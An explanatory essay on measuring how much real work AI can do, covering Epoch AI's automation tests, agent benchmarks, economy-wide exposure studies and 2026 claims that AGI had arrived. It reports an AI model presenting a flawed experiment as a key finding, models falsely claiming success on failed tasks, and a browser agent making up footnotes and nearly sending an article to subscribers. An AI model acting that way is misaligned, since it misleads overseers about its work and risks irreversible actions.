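Unlike the freelancers in the Remote Labor Index, who worked from complete briefs, employees usually have to find the files, pick up the house style and work out what a colleague wants. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested AI on this kind of work using its own staff's tasks. Brand and Burnham had already argued in Epoch's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that tests such as GDPval are too self-contained to show full automation.

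In October 2026 the best models met 65% of Epoch's criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The standard was what Epoch would accept from an employee. All the tasks were computer work, and cost didn't affect the score.

### One researcher's three tasks

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, describes how he began in February by trying to hand three tasks to AI. He chose tasks he expected to be fairly hard for AI, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and counted a task as done only if he would use the result himself.

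One task was to rebuild the website for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation, which has more than 40 parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could refer to the research paper and the original site. It quickly produced a working website, but many of the site's predictions differed greatly from the real model's, and it lacked a feature for comparing settings. A visitor who had never seen the original might not have noticed that the graphs were wrong.

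Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He supplied the data and pointed it to earlier articles as examples of style. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey's questions, and explained one surprising result with unsupported claims. Ho gave it about 40 comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems, but others appeared, and he decided he would be better off rewriting the article from scratch.

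The last task, which takes Ho about two hours, was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to the newsletter service Substack. Claude, operating a web browser, couldn't copy and paste the whole text. On a second try it started reading the article one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

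Ho forecast when AI would succeed at each task on its first try, though for the article this still included two rounds of comments.

| Task | Chance by end of 2026 | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

He expected AI to be able to build the website first, although he finds writing an article much easier. He could base his website forecast on METR's time horizons, but he had no trend to extend for writing and relied on intuition. METR's horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon becomes three to eight minutes, which helps explain why an agent that could build a website couldn't publish an article.

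Ho doesn't expect to lose his job in 2029 even if all three forecasts are right. For example, if AI became better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, the staff would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks work could keep shifting like this for several more years before AI can do his whole job.

### Eleven tasks and six models

Epoch expanded Ho's experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports, published in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

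Epoch graded the work by hand, according to *Kelly Hong*, its page about the researcher who led the project. The graders used a list of criteria for each task, and a score of 100% meant Epoch would be happy to automate it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with about 65% each. These models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgment or infer a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the clearly defined work.

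Epoch said it would have rejected or revised everything, which could mean anything from a report with a false conclusion to one that needs ten minutes of editing. People's first drafts often need revision too, and Ho says he usually gets plenty of helpful comments on his. New employees can also ask questions, which the models could not do. Measuring how far the models are from a new employee would require grading new employees' first attempts against the same criteria.

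In November Epoch tested six models again, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI capability, so a model can lead on standard tests and still fall short at this work. But the two reports were only 40 days apart, and a model could improve a great deal in that time without reaching the 100% pass mark.

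### The experiment with too few tokens

GPT-6 Astra made an instructive mistake in October while running a small pilot experiment on other AI models. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an experimenter can limit how many tokens each run uses. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning counts toward the limit. If a model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the run ends without an answer.

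Astra set the limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. Hong and colleagues considered this a fault in the set-up, but Astra presented it as a key finding about what the models could do.

Suppose a careful model answers correctly in 90% of the runs it finishes but runs out of tokens in 40% of all its runs. A quicker model is right in 70% of the runs it finishes and runs out in only 4%. If both do the same number of runs, 22% of all runs produce no answer, as in Astra's experiment. Counting those runs as wrong gives the careful model 54% and the quicker one 67%, so the experiment would rank the less accurate model first purely because of the token limit. A researcher might deliberately study how models perform with few tokens, but would have to describe the results that way.

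Raising the limit and repeating the experiment would be easy. Noticing that something went wrong is harder, and a manager who read only Astra's conclusions might miss it. Someone would have to look at the empty runs and ask why they were empty, so a person who could have designed the experiment needs to check the work carefully.

AI often presents failed work as finished. Zapier, a company that connects business software, runs AutomationBench, a test of office processes that span several programs. In one analysis, Claude Opus wrongly reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. Those models are no longer the newest, but Astra made a similar mistake.

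### Two kinds of chart

Claude Fable 5.1 failed in a different way when Epoch asked it to design a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style. The model put so much information into the chart that the chart didn't communicate anything effectively. An Epoch designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart.

The designer had to decide what readers needed to see and leave out the rest. Examples of good charts don't show these decisions directly, because the omitted information isn't there. The decisions are also hard to turn into a grading criterion. A grader can easily check for labelled axes and correct numbers, but a cluttered chart could pass both checks. Whether a reader will understand the point in a few seconds is a matter of judgment, and it may be the most important thing for a published chart.

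However, the same model could make basic charts well enough that Epoch dropped that task from the test. Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. AI clearly covers this task already, at least for the charts that succeed.

"Most of the time" would not be good enough for every task, but it can be for a basic chart, which is quick to check and redo. Suppose a person needs 30 minutes to make a chart and three minutes to check one, and the AI succeeds 80% of the time. Checking every chart and redoing the failures takes an average of nine minutes per chart, a saving of 70%. Checking the AI's work on Astra's experiment, by contrast, could take hours.

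If the removed task had stayed in as a twelfth and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's average would have risen only from 65% to about 68%, counting every task equally. But the number of tasks done to Epoch's standard would have gone from none to one. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that AI can do, models could continue to fail nearly every remaining task even as AI takes over more of Epoch's work.

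### Why 65% of the criteria isn't 65% of the way

Hong and colleagues warn that the models may be meeting the easier criteria. The models were good at suggesting promising research directions, for example, but worse at turning them into experiments that someone could run. The remaining 35% of the criteria may therefore take much more than 35% of the effort.

A task with many criteria also gives a model many chances to fail. If a task has $n$ criteria and the model meets each with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all of them is

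$$P(\text{all}) = p^n$$

| Criteria met on average | All 10 met | All 20 met |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

Real failures tend to cluster, since a model that misunderstands the request will probably miss several criteria at once. Complete success is therefore more likely than the table implies at the same average. But the share of acceptable work should still stay low for a long time, then rise quickly as the average approaches 100%. An employer might see little change as the average goes from 65% to 80%, but a great deal as it goes from 90% to 99%. Hong and colleagues also expect people to hand over more tasks as AI reaches the full standard in each.

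Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs GDPval-AA, found a similar gap in a test called AA-Briefcase. Models work on projects that would take people several weeks, using thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models often missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

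Partial credit doesn't measure time saved either. Work that meets 65% of the criteria might need a few minutes of corrections, or it might save no time, as with the article Ho wanted to rewrite. An employer would learn more by measuring how long staff take to bring each piece of work up to standard.

### Agents' Last Exam

The difference between partial credit and complete success matters just as much in Agents' Last Exam, a test built at the University of California, Berkeley, from assignments by working professionals. Yiyou Sun, one of its main authors, said the team wanted to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. Agents completed only about one task in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. Tech Jack Solutions reports a score of 22% for Claude Fable 5, which is probably the share of tasks it completed.

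OpenAI published much higher scores when it launched its new models in November. These scores include partial credit, as IBTimes UK explains. Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* lists them with the cost per task.

| Model | Partial credit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 78.3% | $2.89 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 73.0% | $1.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 72.8% | $60.05 |

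The 22% for Fable 5 and the 72.8% for Fable 5.2 measure different things, so they don't show that the success rate more than tripled, though the models probably did improve. Astra's partial-credit average of 78.3% doesn't show how many tasks it completed. It could have met 78.3% of the requirements on every task and finished none, or done 78.3% of the tasks perfectly and failed the rest entirely. The earlier result of one in four comes from older models, so it doesn't settle this.

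Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 looks more solid. Fable's score covers 113 of the 122 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a different model had been used instead. Even with full marks on those nine, Fable would have scored only 74.8%.

OpenAI's launch results also included two tests with stricter scoring. AutomationBench's official score counts a task only if every check passes, and Astra scored 52.4% to Fable 5.2's 51.4%. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, requires each submission to meet every requirement, and a material factual error such as an invented citation reduces the submission's score to zero. Astra scored 15% and Fable 5.2 scored 7.2%. The three tests use different tasks, so the scoring rule explains only part of the difference between 78% and 15%. But a law firm would be wrong to take the 78% as the share of assignments it could safely hand over.

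### How far Epoch's results apply

Epoch is one small organisation, and its work, such as writing reports on AI data centres, is unusual. Many offices have far more routine paperwork, which AI might do better. Epoch also publishes under its own name, so it may insist on a higher standard than a company would for an internal memo.

The test also had only 11 tasks. If they were a random sample of Epoch's work, a model that failed all of them could still be able to do up to about 24% of such work acceptably, at the usual 95% confidence level. But the sample wasn't random, because Epoch chose the tasks and had already removed one that AI could do.

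Epoch's staff set the criteria and graded the results for tasks from their own jobs. They know better than any outsider what the organisation needs, but they might grade too harshly because the AI could replace them, or dislike work merely because it differs from their own. Epoch's willingness to hand over its basic charts to AI is some evidence against this. A stronger check would be to mix the AI's work with the staff's and have people from similar organisations grade it all without knowing which was which.

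## Counting covered tasks across the whole economy

Epoch could test AI closely on 11 tasks because its staff knew what good work looked like. O\*NET lists 18,796 tasks, and nobody has tested AI on all of them with experienced workers judging the results. Even GDPval covers only 44 occupations. Researchers who want a figure for all work have to use methods that take less work per task, and each supports a different claim.

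Studies measure whether AI covers a task, such as reconciling a bank statement, in different ways. In the approach that Eloundou and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, a rater reads a description of the task and judges whether AI would speed it up. In a simulation, researchers give an AI system a made-up company's records and check what it does with them. A usage index counts how often people use a chatbot for this kind of work.

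The rating is an opinion about what AI could do. The simulation provides evidence about a simplified version of the task, and the usage count shows that people think AI is worth trying. AI covers the task only if an employer accepts the result without anyone redoing it, and none of these measures establishes that.

### A simulated worker for every task

Wan and colleagues tried to build tests for all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET. They searched 4.5 million public conversations between people and chatbots for requests that matched O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities. They found at least 50 suitable requests for only 143 activities, or 7%. They estimate that a search with far more resources would have found enough for 39%, so public chat logs contain few examples of most kinds of work.

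To fill the gap, the researchers had GPT-5-mini play a worker. An interviewer asked this imaginary worker for a prompt that saved 90–100% of the time a task takes. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, checked that someone in the occupation would really do this and that the prompt contained enough information to answer. If the prompt failed, the interviewer asked for one that saved less time. Producing prompts for 43 of GDPval's occupations cost less than $1,000, while the researchers estimate that GDPval's tasks cost at least $500,000.

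The published scores cover ten models on 226 tests. A language model rated each answer as better or worse than one from an older model, o3-mini. This is a reasonable way to rank models, but it has no pass mark. A model could beat o3-mini on every contract and still write contracts that a lawyer would reject, so the scores can't be used to count covered tasks.

The researchers' main checks also compare rankings. On 20 activities with both real and invented requests, the models ranked similarly on the two kinds, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated ones about 0). The rankings from the occupation tests agreed with GDPval's to the same degree.

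A separate simulation produced their estimate that AI could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. In one example, a simulated computer programmer splits the design of a program into eight steps that take 290 minutes in total. AI shortens a 30-minute conversation with a product manager by 10 minutes, and 45 minutes of work on the core algorithm by 25 minutes. Across all eight steps it saves 115 minutes, or 40%, before the researchers remove any steps that belong to other tasks. A task counts as at least moderately exposed if AI saves 25% or more of the time.

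The advantage over a bare rating is that a real programmer could read the steps and object that the conversation would take just as long as before. But the estimates include no such objections, because language models supplied the steps, the minutes and the savings. Wan and colleagues run each simulation three times and take the median, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. The correlation with GDPval doesn't validate the time savings either, because it concerns only the tests.

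Records of Claude use offer some support for the simulation. It predicts savings of at least 25% for 73% of tasks with noticeable Claude use, compared with roughly 40% of all tasks, so it seems to identify tasks where AI helps. The size of the savings remains a guess.

### Simulating the work itself

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI agent on tasks instead of estimating how much time it would save. The agent, built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, was given almost 5,000 workplace scenarios from nine occupations. In each one, it had to choose the right software tools and give them the right instructions, such as which file to open or which dates to search.

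The agent made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. It averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the intended sequence of steps, so it usually had a sensible plan but got details wrong. These errors compound, as with Epoch's criteria. If they were independent, a job that needs three correct calls would succeed only 22% of the time.

When a simulated user helped the agent, the agent completed more of the sequence but made more mistakes in its tool calls and more claims that the tools' output didn't support. A person who only steers the agent and glances at the final result could miss these problems.

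Kimi wrote the scenarios and played both the software and the user, and a language model graded the results. Real software has expired passwords and badly named files, which a simulated version probably leaves out. The scenarios also draw on only 130 O\*NET tasks, less than 1% of the list, and Kimi has newer versions. The 60% is a result for one model in nine occupations and can't be extended to the whole economy.

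### What people use AI for

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by O\*NET task. In the first edition, from February 2025, 36% of occupations had people using Claude for at least a quarter of their tasks, and 4% had people using it for at least three quarters, according to SD Times' *Anthropic releases dataset that provides insight into how AI is influencing labor*. By the March 2026 edition, the share of occupations where people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks had reached about 49%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

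Somerstep and colleagues repeated the exercise with about 790,000 publicly available work-related chats. They found that people used AI for three quarters of the tasks in only 0.4% of occupations, a tenth of Anthropic's first figure. Much of the difference could come from the data and the method. Some of the chats were with models as old as GPT-3.5, and the researchers had to set their own threshold for how many conversations a task needed to count as used.

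Computer programmers score 75% on Anthropic's stricter measure, which produced the 33% for computer and mathematical occupations. Thirty percent of all workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. Shared tasks count for half, so an occupation would also score 75% if people handed half of their work to Claude and did the other half jointly with it. The 75% therefore doesn't mean that Claude does three quarters of programmers' work.

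Use is far below what the simulations suggest is possible. Of the 7,159 tasks on which Wan and colleagues predict savings of at least 25%, 79% have little or no recorded Claude use. These tasks include summarising contract clauses, for architects, and reconciling accounts, for online merchants.

Some of this gap comes from the definition of use. A task counts as used only if it makes up at least 0.0025% (one in 40,000) of work-related conversations on Claude's website. A task in a very small occupation could fall below that even if everyone in the occupation used Claude for it, and ChatGPT use doesn't count. The rest of the gap could reflect slow adoption or simulated savings that don't exist. The data can't separate these explanations.

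Asking workers avoids some of these problems. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a survey to its index, in which about 9,700 Claude users estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were generally higher than recorded use in their occupations and lower than the theoretical ratings. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

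These answers come closer to measuring coverage than usage records do, because the question was about AI doing tasks alone. But the respondents were regular Claude users, and about 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of American workers. Respondents with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. Experienced workers may know about parts of the job that beginners haven't encountered, or they may do different tasks.

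Different methods can give very different results for legal work. Language models could in theory speed up 89% of legal tasks, according to Anthropic ratings reproduced by Euronews (2026). Yet Somerstep and colleagues found less use of AI in legal work than in any other white-collar field, and legal work had the lowest success rate in the MIT study. These results are compatible because a lawyer can save time with a draft that still needs editing before it goes to a client.

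### One occupation, several percentages

Even if researchers knew exactly which tasks AI covers, they would still have to decide how to add them up. For example, a property manager might have ten tasks in a 40-hour week, with AI covering the six shortest.

| Task | Hours a week | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tenants' routine emails | 2.5 | Yes |
| Check rental applications | 2 | Yes |
| Log repair requests | 2 | Yes |
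| Write listings | 1.5 | Yes |
| Send rent reminders | 1 | Yes |
| Write the owners' monthly report | 1 | Yes |
| Show flats | 9 | No |
| Supervise repairs | 8 | No |
| Inspect flats | 7 | No |
| Settle disputes between neighbours | 6 | No |

AI covers 60% of the occupation if every task counts equally, but 25% if tasks are weighted by hours (10 out of 40). The 2023 exposure study instead gave O\*NET's core tasks full weight and supplemental tasks half. If the six short tasks were all supplemental and the other four core, the covered tasks would have a weight of 3 out of a total weight of 7, or 43%.

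AI doesn't cover the whole job by any of these methods, because someone still has to show the flats. A count of fully covered jobs would therefore exclude this one. It would have excluded every job in August 2026, when Anthropic's head of economics wrote that AI did not systematically handle all the tasks of any job (McCrory, 2026, *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?*).

Weighting by wages gives the same 25% as weighting by hours here, because the property manager earns the same for every hour. The two methods can give different results when researchers combine occupations with different wages. Suppose an office worker earns $53 an hour, a driver earns $23, and both work the same hours. If AI covers half of the office worker's time and none of the driver's, it covers 25% of their combined hours but 35% of their combined wages. Hours better measure how much human time AI could free, while wages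 seem closer to what OpenAI means by "economically valuable work".

### How long does each task take?

O\*NET records how often people do each task but not how long it takes them, so researchers have mostly weighted tasks by importance, frequency or the core label. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, estimated the missing durations for 876 occupations. If people do task $i$ on average $f_i$ times a day and it takes $w_i$ hours each time, all the tasks together have to fill the working day, which the researchers set at seven hours:

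$$\sum_i f_i w_i = 7$$

Many sets of durations would satisfy this equation. To narrow them down, the researchers had GPT-5.2 compare tasks in pairs and judge which takes longer. They then looked for durations that fitted both the frequencies and the resulting order. Where several sets fitted, they chose the one with the largest gap between the longest and shortest tasks.

The results can change an occupation's exposure dramatically.

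| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

AI could help massage therapists write treatment plans and keep records, but they spend most of their time on other things. Actuaries do several tasks that AI can't speed up much, such as negotiating terms and testifying before public agencies, but they spend far less time on those than on analysing statistics and calculating premiums.

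Weighting tasks by time lowers exposure for most occupations and raises it for the most exposed ones. It also changes 11 of the 25 occupations on the list of the most exposed. Nine of the 11 that leave the list are clerical or customer service jobs, including bookkeeping clerks, and several of the occupations that join it are analytical, such as economists and statisticians. A government that used the unweighted list to decide whom to retrain might therefore pick the wrong people.

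The researchers also asked 52 workers in five occupations to rank their own tasks by duration. The workers' combined rankings agreed with the estimates about as well as individual workers agreed with one another. This supports the estimated order of the tasks but not the estimated hours, which nobody measured. In 64% of occupations, the ranking conflicted with the task frequencies, so the researchers had to drop some of the ranking. The 89% for actuaries could easily be off by a fair amount, but the difference between 37% and 89% is probably too large to come from these errors alone. Work diaries from a few dozen actuaries would settle whether it does.

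### Physical work, unlisted work and new work

Whether the total includes physical work matters even more than the weighting. Physical tasks take up 46% of American working hours, according to El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026), a summary of research by Anthropic. If AI covered half of the other work, it would cover 27% of the total.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks, which make up 34% of all working hours. About half of all work is exposed to language models alone, and adding robots could in principle raise this to about 80%.

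But today's robots can do half of the physical work only in places built around them, such as assembly lines. They can't do another 26% at all. The remaining quarter, which they can do in less controlled places, makes up only about 11% of all working hours.

Robots are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of tasks, compared with 34% in the same research when cost is ignored. A robot that packs goods by hand costs $45,400 a year, slightly less than the $49,000 it costs to employ a person, but replacing welders, cleaners or dishwashers costs roughly four to six times as much as employing them. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, it will take 40 years for the cost-competitive share to reach 10%.

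Work that isn't on O\*NET's task lists is harder to count. O\*NET's survey gives workers a list of tasks already associated with their occupation and asks how important each one is, as *Where can AI be used?* (2026) explains. The list can easily miss things people do without thinking of them as tasks, such as helping a new colleague or noticing that a customer sounds worried. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues allow one hour of an eight-hour day for everything outside the list, including lunch. If the property manager spends another five hours a week on unlisted work that AI can't do, the job's coverage falls from 25% to 22%. If AI can do that work, coverage rises to 33%.

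AI also creates tasks. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes employees who spend more of their time on "meta-work", such as monitoring AI agents and building tools to see what the agents are doing. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that meta-work grew from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic, so this may be an early sign of what happens elsewhere or may be peculiar to an AI company.

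Changes to the task list can make coverage fall even when AI is doing more. Suppose the property manager hands over all six covered tasks and takes on one new task, supervising the AI for three hours a week. If O\*NET later updates its list to match what property managers do, it could drop the six tasks. AI would then cover none of the five tasks on the list, although it does ten hours of work a week that a person used to do. Researchers can avoid this by keeping a fixed list from a stated year and reporting new tasks separately.

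### Making "AI can do X% of work" checkable

It can also be unclear whether a percentage refers to kinds of work or amounts of work. Anthropic's economists modelled a modest scenario in which, by 2030, AI affects a fifth of all tasks and people use it in a fifth of the cases it could handle (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model*, 2026). If all tasks are the same size, AI is then involved in 4% of the work, so either 20% or 4% could appear in a headline about this scenario.

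For the property manager, "AI can do 60% of the job" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that, in November 2026, a named AI system could do six of the ten tasks on a published list, and that those six tasks took up 25% of her working hours in 2025. The claim would also include three conditions: her employer accepted at least 95% of the system's work on each task without changes, nobody helped the system or checked its work, and the system cost less than her wages for the same hours. Another researcher could repeat that test and get a different answer. If people did check the work, the claim should include the time they spent.

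Researchers who make a claim about the whole economy also need to explain how they chose the tasks they tested. The most direct approach would be to draw tasks at random from O\*NET, with longer and more common tasks more likely to be picked, and have experienced workers judge AI's attempts. With 400 tasks, the result would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. None of the studies described here has done this, although it needn't be very expensive. Wan and colleagues put the cost of reviewing GDPval's tasks at roughly $430 each. At that rate, reviewing 400 tasks would cost about $170,000, and writing the tasks and judging the results would add to that. Physical tasks would have to stay in the sample and count as failures unless a robot could do them, because without them the study would measure only how much computer work AI can do.

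## The 2026 claims that human-level AI has arrived

Nobody has yet counted covered tasks across the whole economy in this way, but in 2026 several well-known people, using very different standards, announced that AI had already reached human level. The two most prominent announcements came after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and neither included a test that anyone could apply.

### Who said it, and by what standard

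The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" in its essay *2026*, published early that year, and announced that AGI had arrived. Sequoia reasoned that figuring things out takes knowledge, reasoning and the persistence to keep trying until something works. By its account, chatbots had the knowledge in 2022, OpenAI's o1 added reasoning in late 2024, and coding agents had just added persistence.

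In Sequoia's example, a founder asks an agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent finds hundreds of people with the right job title, but titles don't show who is good at the work, so it looks for popular conference speakers. It checks which of them have a real following online, then which of those have been posting less lately and might be unhappy in their jobs. After 31 minutes, it has picked one person and drafted an email.

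This is a good example of what agents can do that earlier chatbots couldn't, but it ends before the candidate has replied. She may be posting less because she has a new baby. A recruiter would also have to interest her in the job, arrange interviews and agree on a salary. Sequoia acknowledged that agents still make things up and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach. It estimated that they could work reliably for about 30 minutes, so a manager would have to check on one about 16 times in a working day. It did not expect them to work reliably for a full day until 2028.

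In February four academics at the University of California San Diego made a more careful case in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher, wrote it with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include machine learning and linguistics. They consider breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within each). According to Johnson, who described the comment for the university, they conclude that language models have general intelligence if individual humans do.

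Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in mid-2026 that AI had become "as smart as a person" about three months earlier. He said that 99% of the time he gets a better answer from AI than from almost any expert he can reach, according to TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago* (2026). But answering questions is only part of an expert's job, and someone who needs to ask a doctor a question often can't tell which of two answers is better. GPT-5.5, one of the three models he named, won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons but completed only 6.3% of the Remote Labor Index's projects to a professional standard.

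When OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought the company had reached AGI, but left readers to decide. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, but quotes it as "systems generally smarter than humans", omitting the charter's condition about economically valuable work. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI a "blurry thing" and said that Astra, the model before it or the model after it might be the one that crosses most people's threshold.

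Brockman also said that we are now in "the AGI era". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) compares this to saying when the smartphone era began. People can judge such a claim only in retrospect, so no test of Astra could confirm or refute it.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He didn't define AGI in the post, but in March he had accepted the podcaster Lex Fridman's definition of it as AI that could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang told Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, Fortune (2026) reported. In August, according to TechSpot, he told investors that the AGI milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, but a system that can do only certain tasks isn't general.

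People could at least check whether the billion-dollar company exists. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), technology analyst Gil Luria says such a company remains hypothetical until an agent, or one person with an AI model, builds one. Even then, a company's value is a poor measure of how much work its staff can do. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012.

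Most of these people had money at stake. Nvidia sold the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and both venture capital firms invest in AI companies. The four academics have no obvious financial interest, and they give the fullest argument.

### The argument from breadth

Reduced to its steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. No single human can do every intellectual task, yet humans have general intelligence.
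2. General intelligence therefore requires breadth and reasonable depth, not the ability to do everything.
3. Current AI systems have that breadth and depth.
4. So current AI systems have human-level general intelligence.

The first premise is true, but it leaves out people's ability to learn. A bookkeeper who can't read Portuguese could learn to, and when her firm changes its software, she learns the new version on the job. A language model normally stops learning in this sense when its training ends. Brockman answers that a system can write down what it learns and read its notes later, and that this has worked far better than almost anyone expected.

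Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 give him some support. The test puts an AI system in unfamiliar environments, where it must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). It scored 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, but 62.7% with the standard set-up. Still, learning the rules of a small puzzle is very different from learning a job, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a near-perfect score doesn't prove AGI.

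Comparing AI with one human also leaves out how people with different skills divide the world's work. A surgeon who can't fix a boiler calls someone who can. When a model can't do a task, a million copies of it can't either, and rival models often fail at the same tasks. This matters a great deal for claims about who can do the economy's work, though not for claims about intelligence.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute the second premise. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable performance in new situations, and that people have since weakened the term to mean high scores on many tests. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

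Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when AI systems began to have language, because people could then ask them for an open-ended range of things. He and Peter Norvig had argued this in a 2023 essay. Ben Goertzel, who championed the idea of AGI when it was unfashionable, calls the human level an arbitrary point. But if AGI did arrive in 2023, that did not mean AI could match professionals at useful work. GPT-4o, released the following year, lost seven out of eight GDPval comparisons with them.

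Chen and his colleagues answer complaints about AI's made-up facts by pointing out that people have false memories and biases too. This is a good reply to the view that a single error rules out intelligence, but it doesn't show that people and AI make the same kinds of error. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models judged how reliable various news sources were. They often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models gave confident answers. This difference matters to employers, who can plan around a colleague's uncertainty if she admits it. The experiment dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

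Some of the evidence for the third premise is weaker than it sounds. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, each judge chatted with a person and a model at the same time, then had to say which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time. If the two had been indistinguishable, they would have picked the model about half the time, so they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The model was good at seeming human in a short chat, which is little evidence that it could do a person's work.

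The comment's stronger evidence includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. Chen and his colleagues place revolutionary discoveries in a higher tier, which they say general intelligence doesn't require because hardly any human makes one. AI has since made some progress in that tier. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that an internal model produced the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it.

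Quattrociocchi and colleagues had played down AI's earlier proofs as rapid searching and recombining of known techniques, sometimes on problems that were open mainly because they were obscure. The Navier–Stokes problem is well known, so the objection about obscurity doesn't apply to it. But as AGI Society points out, a more capable model than Astra found the proof, so the proof isn't evidence of what Astra can discover.

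A better objection to the third premise is that AI can do well on a test and badly in a real situation that differs only slightly from it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which small changes made models unstable. They also cite Eloundou and colleagues as evidence that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of most jobs, but that study estimated where AI would save time and didn't measure reliability. Epoch's experiment supports them better. By October the best models could do research-level mathematics, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised all their work on its staff's ordinary tasks.

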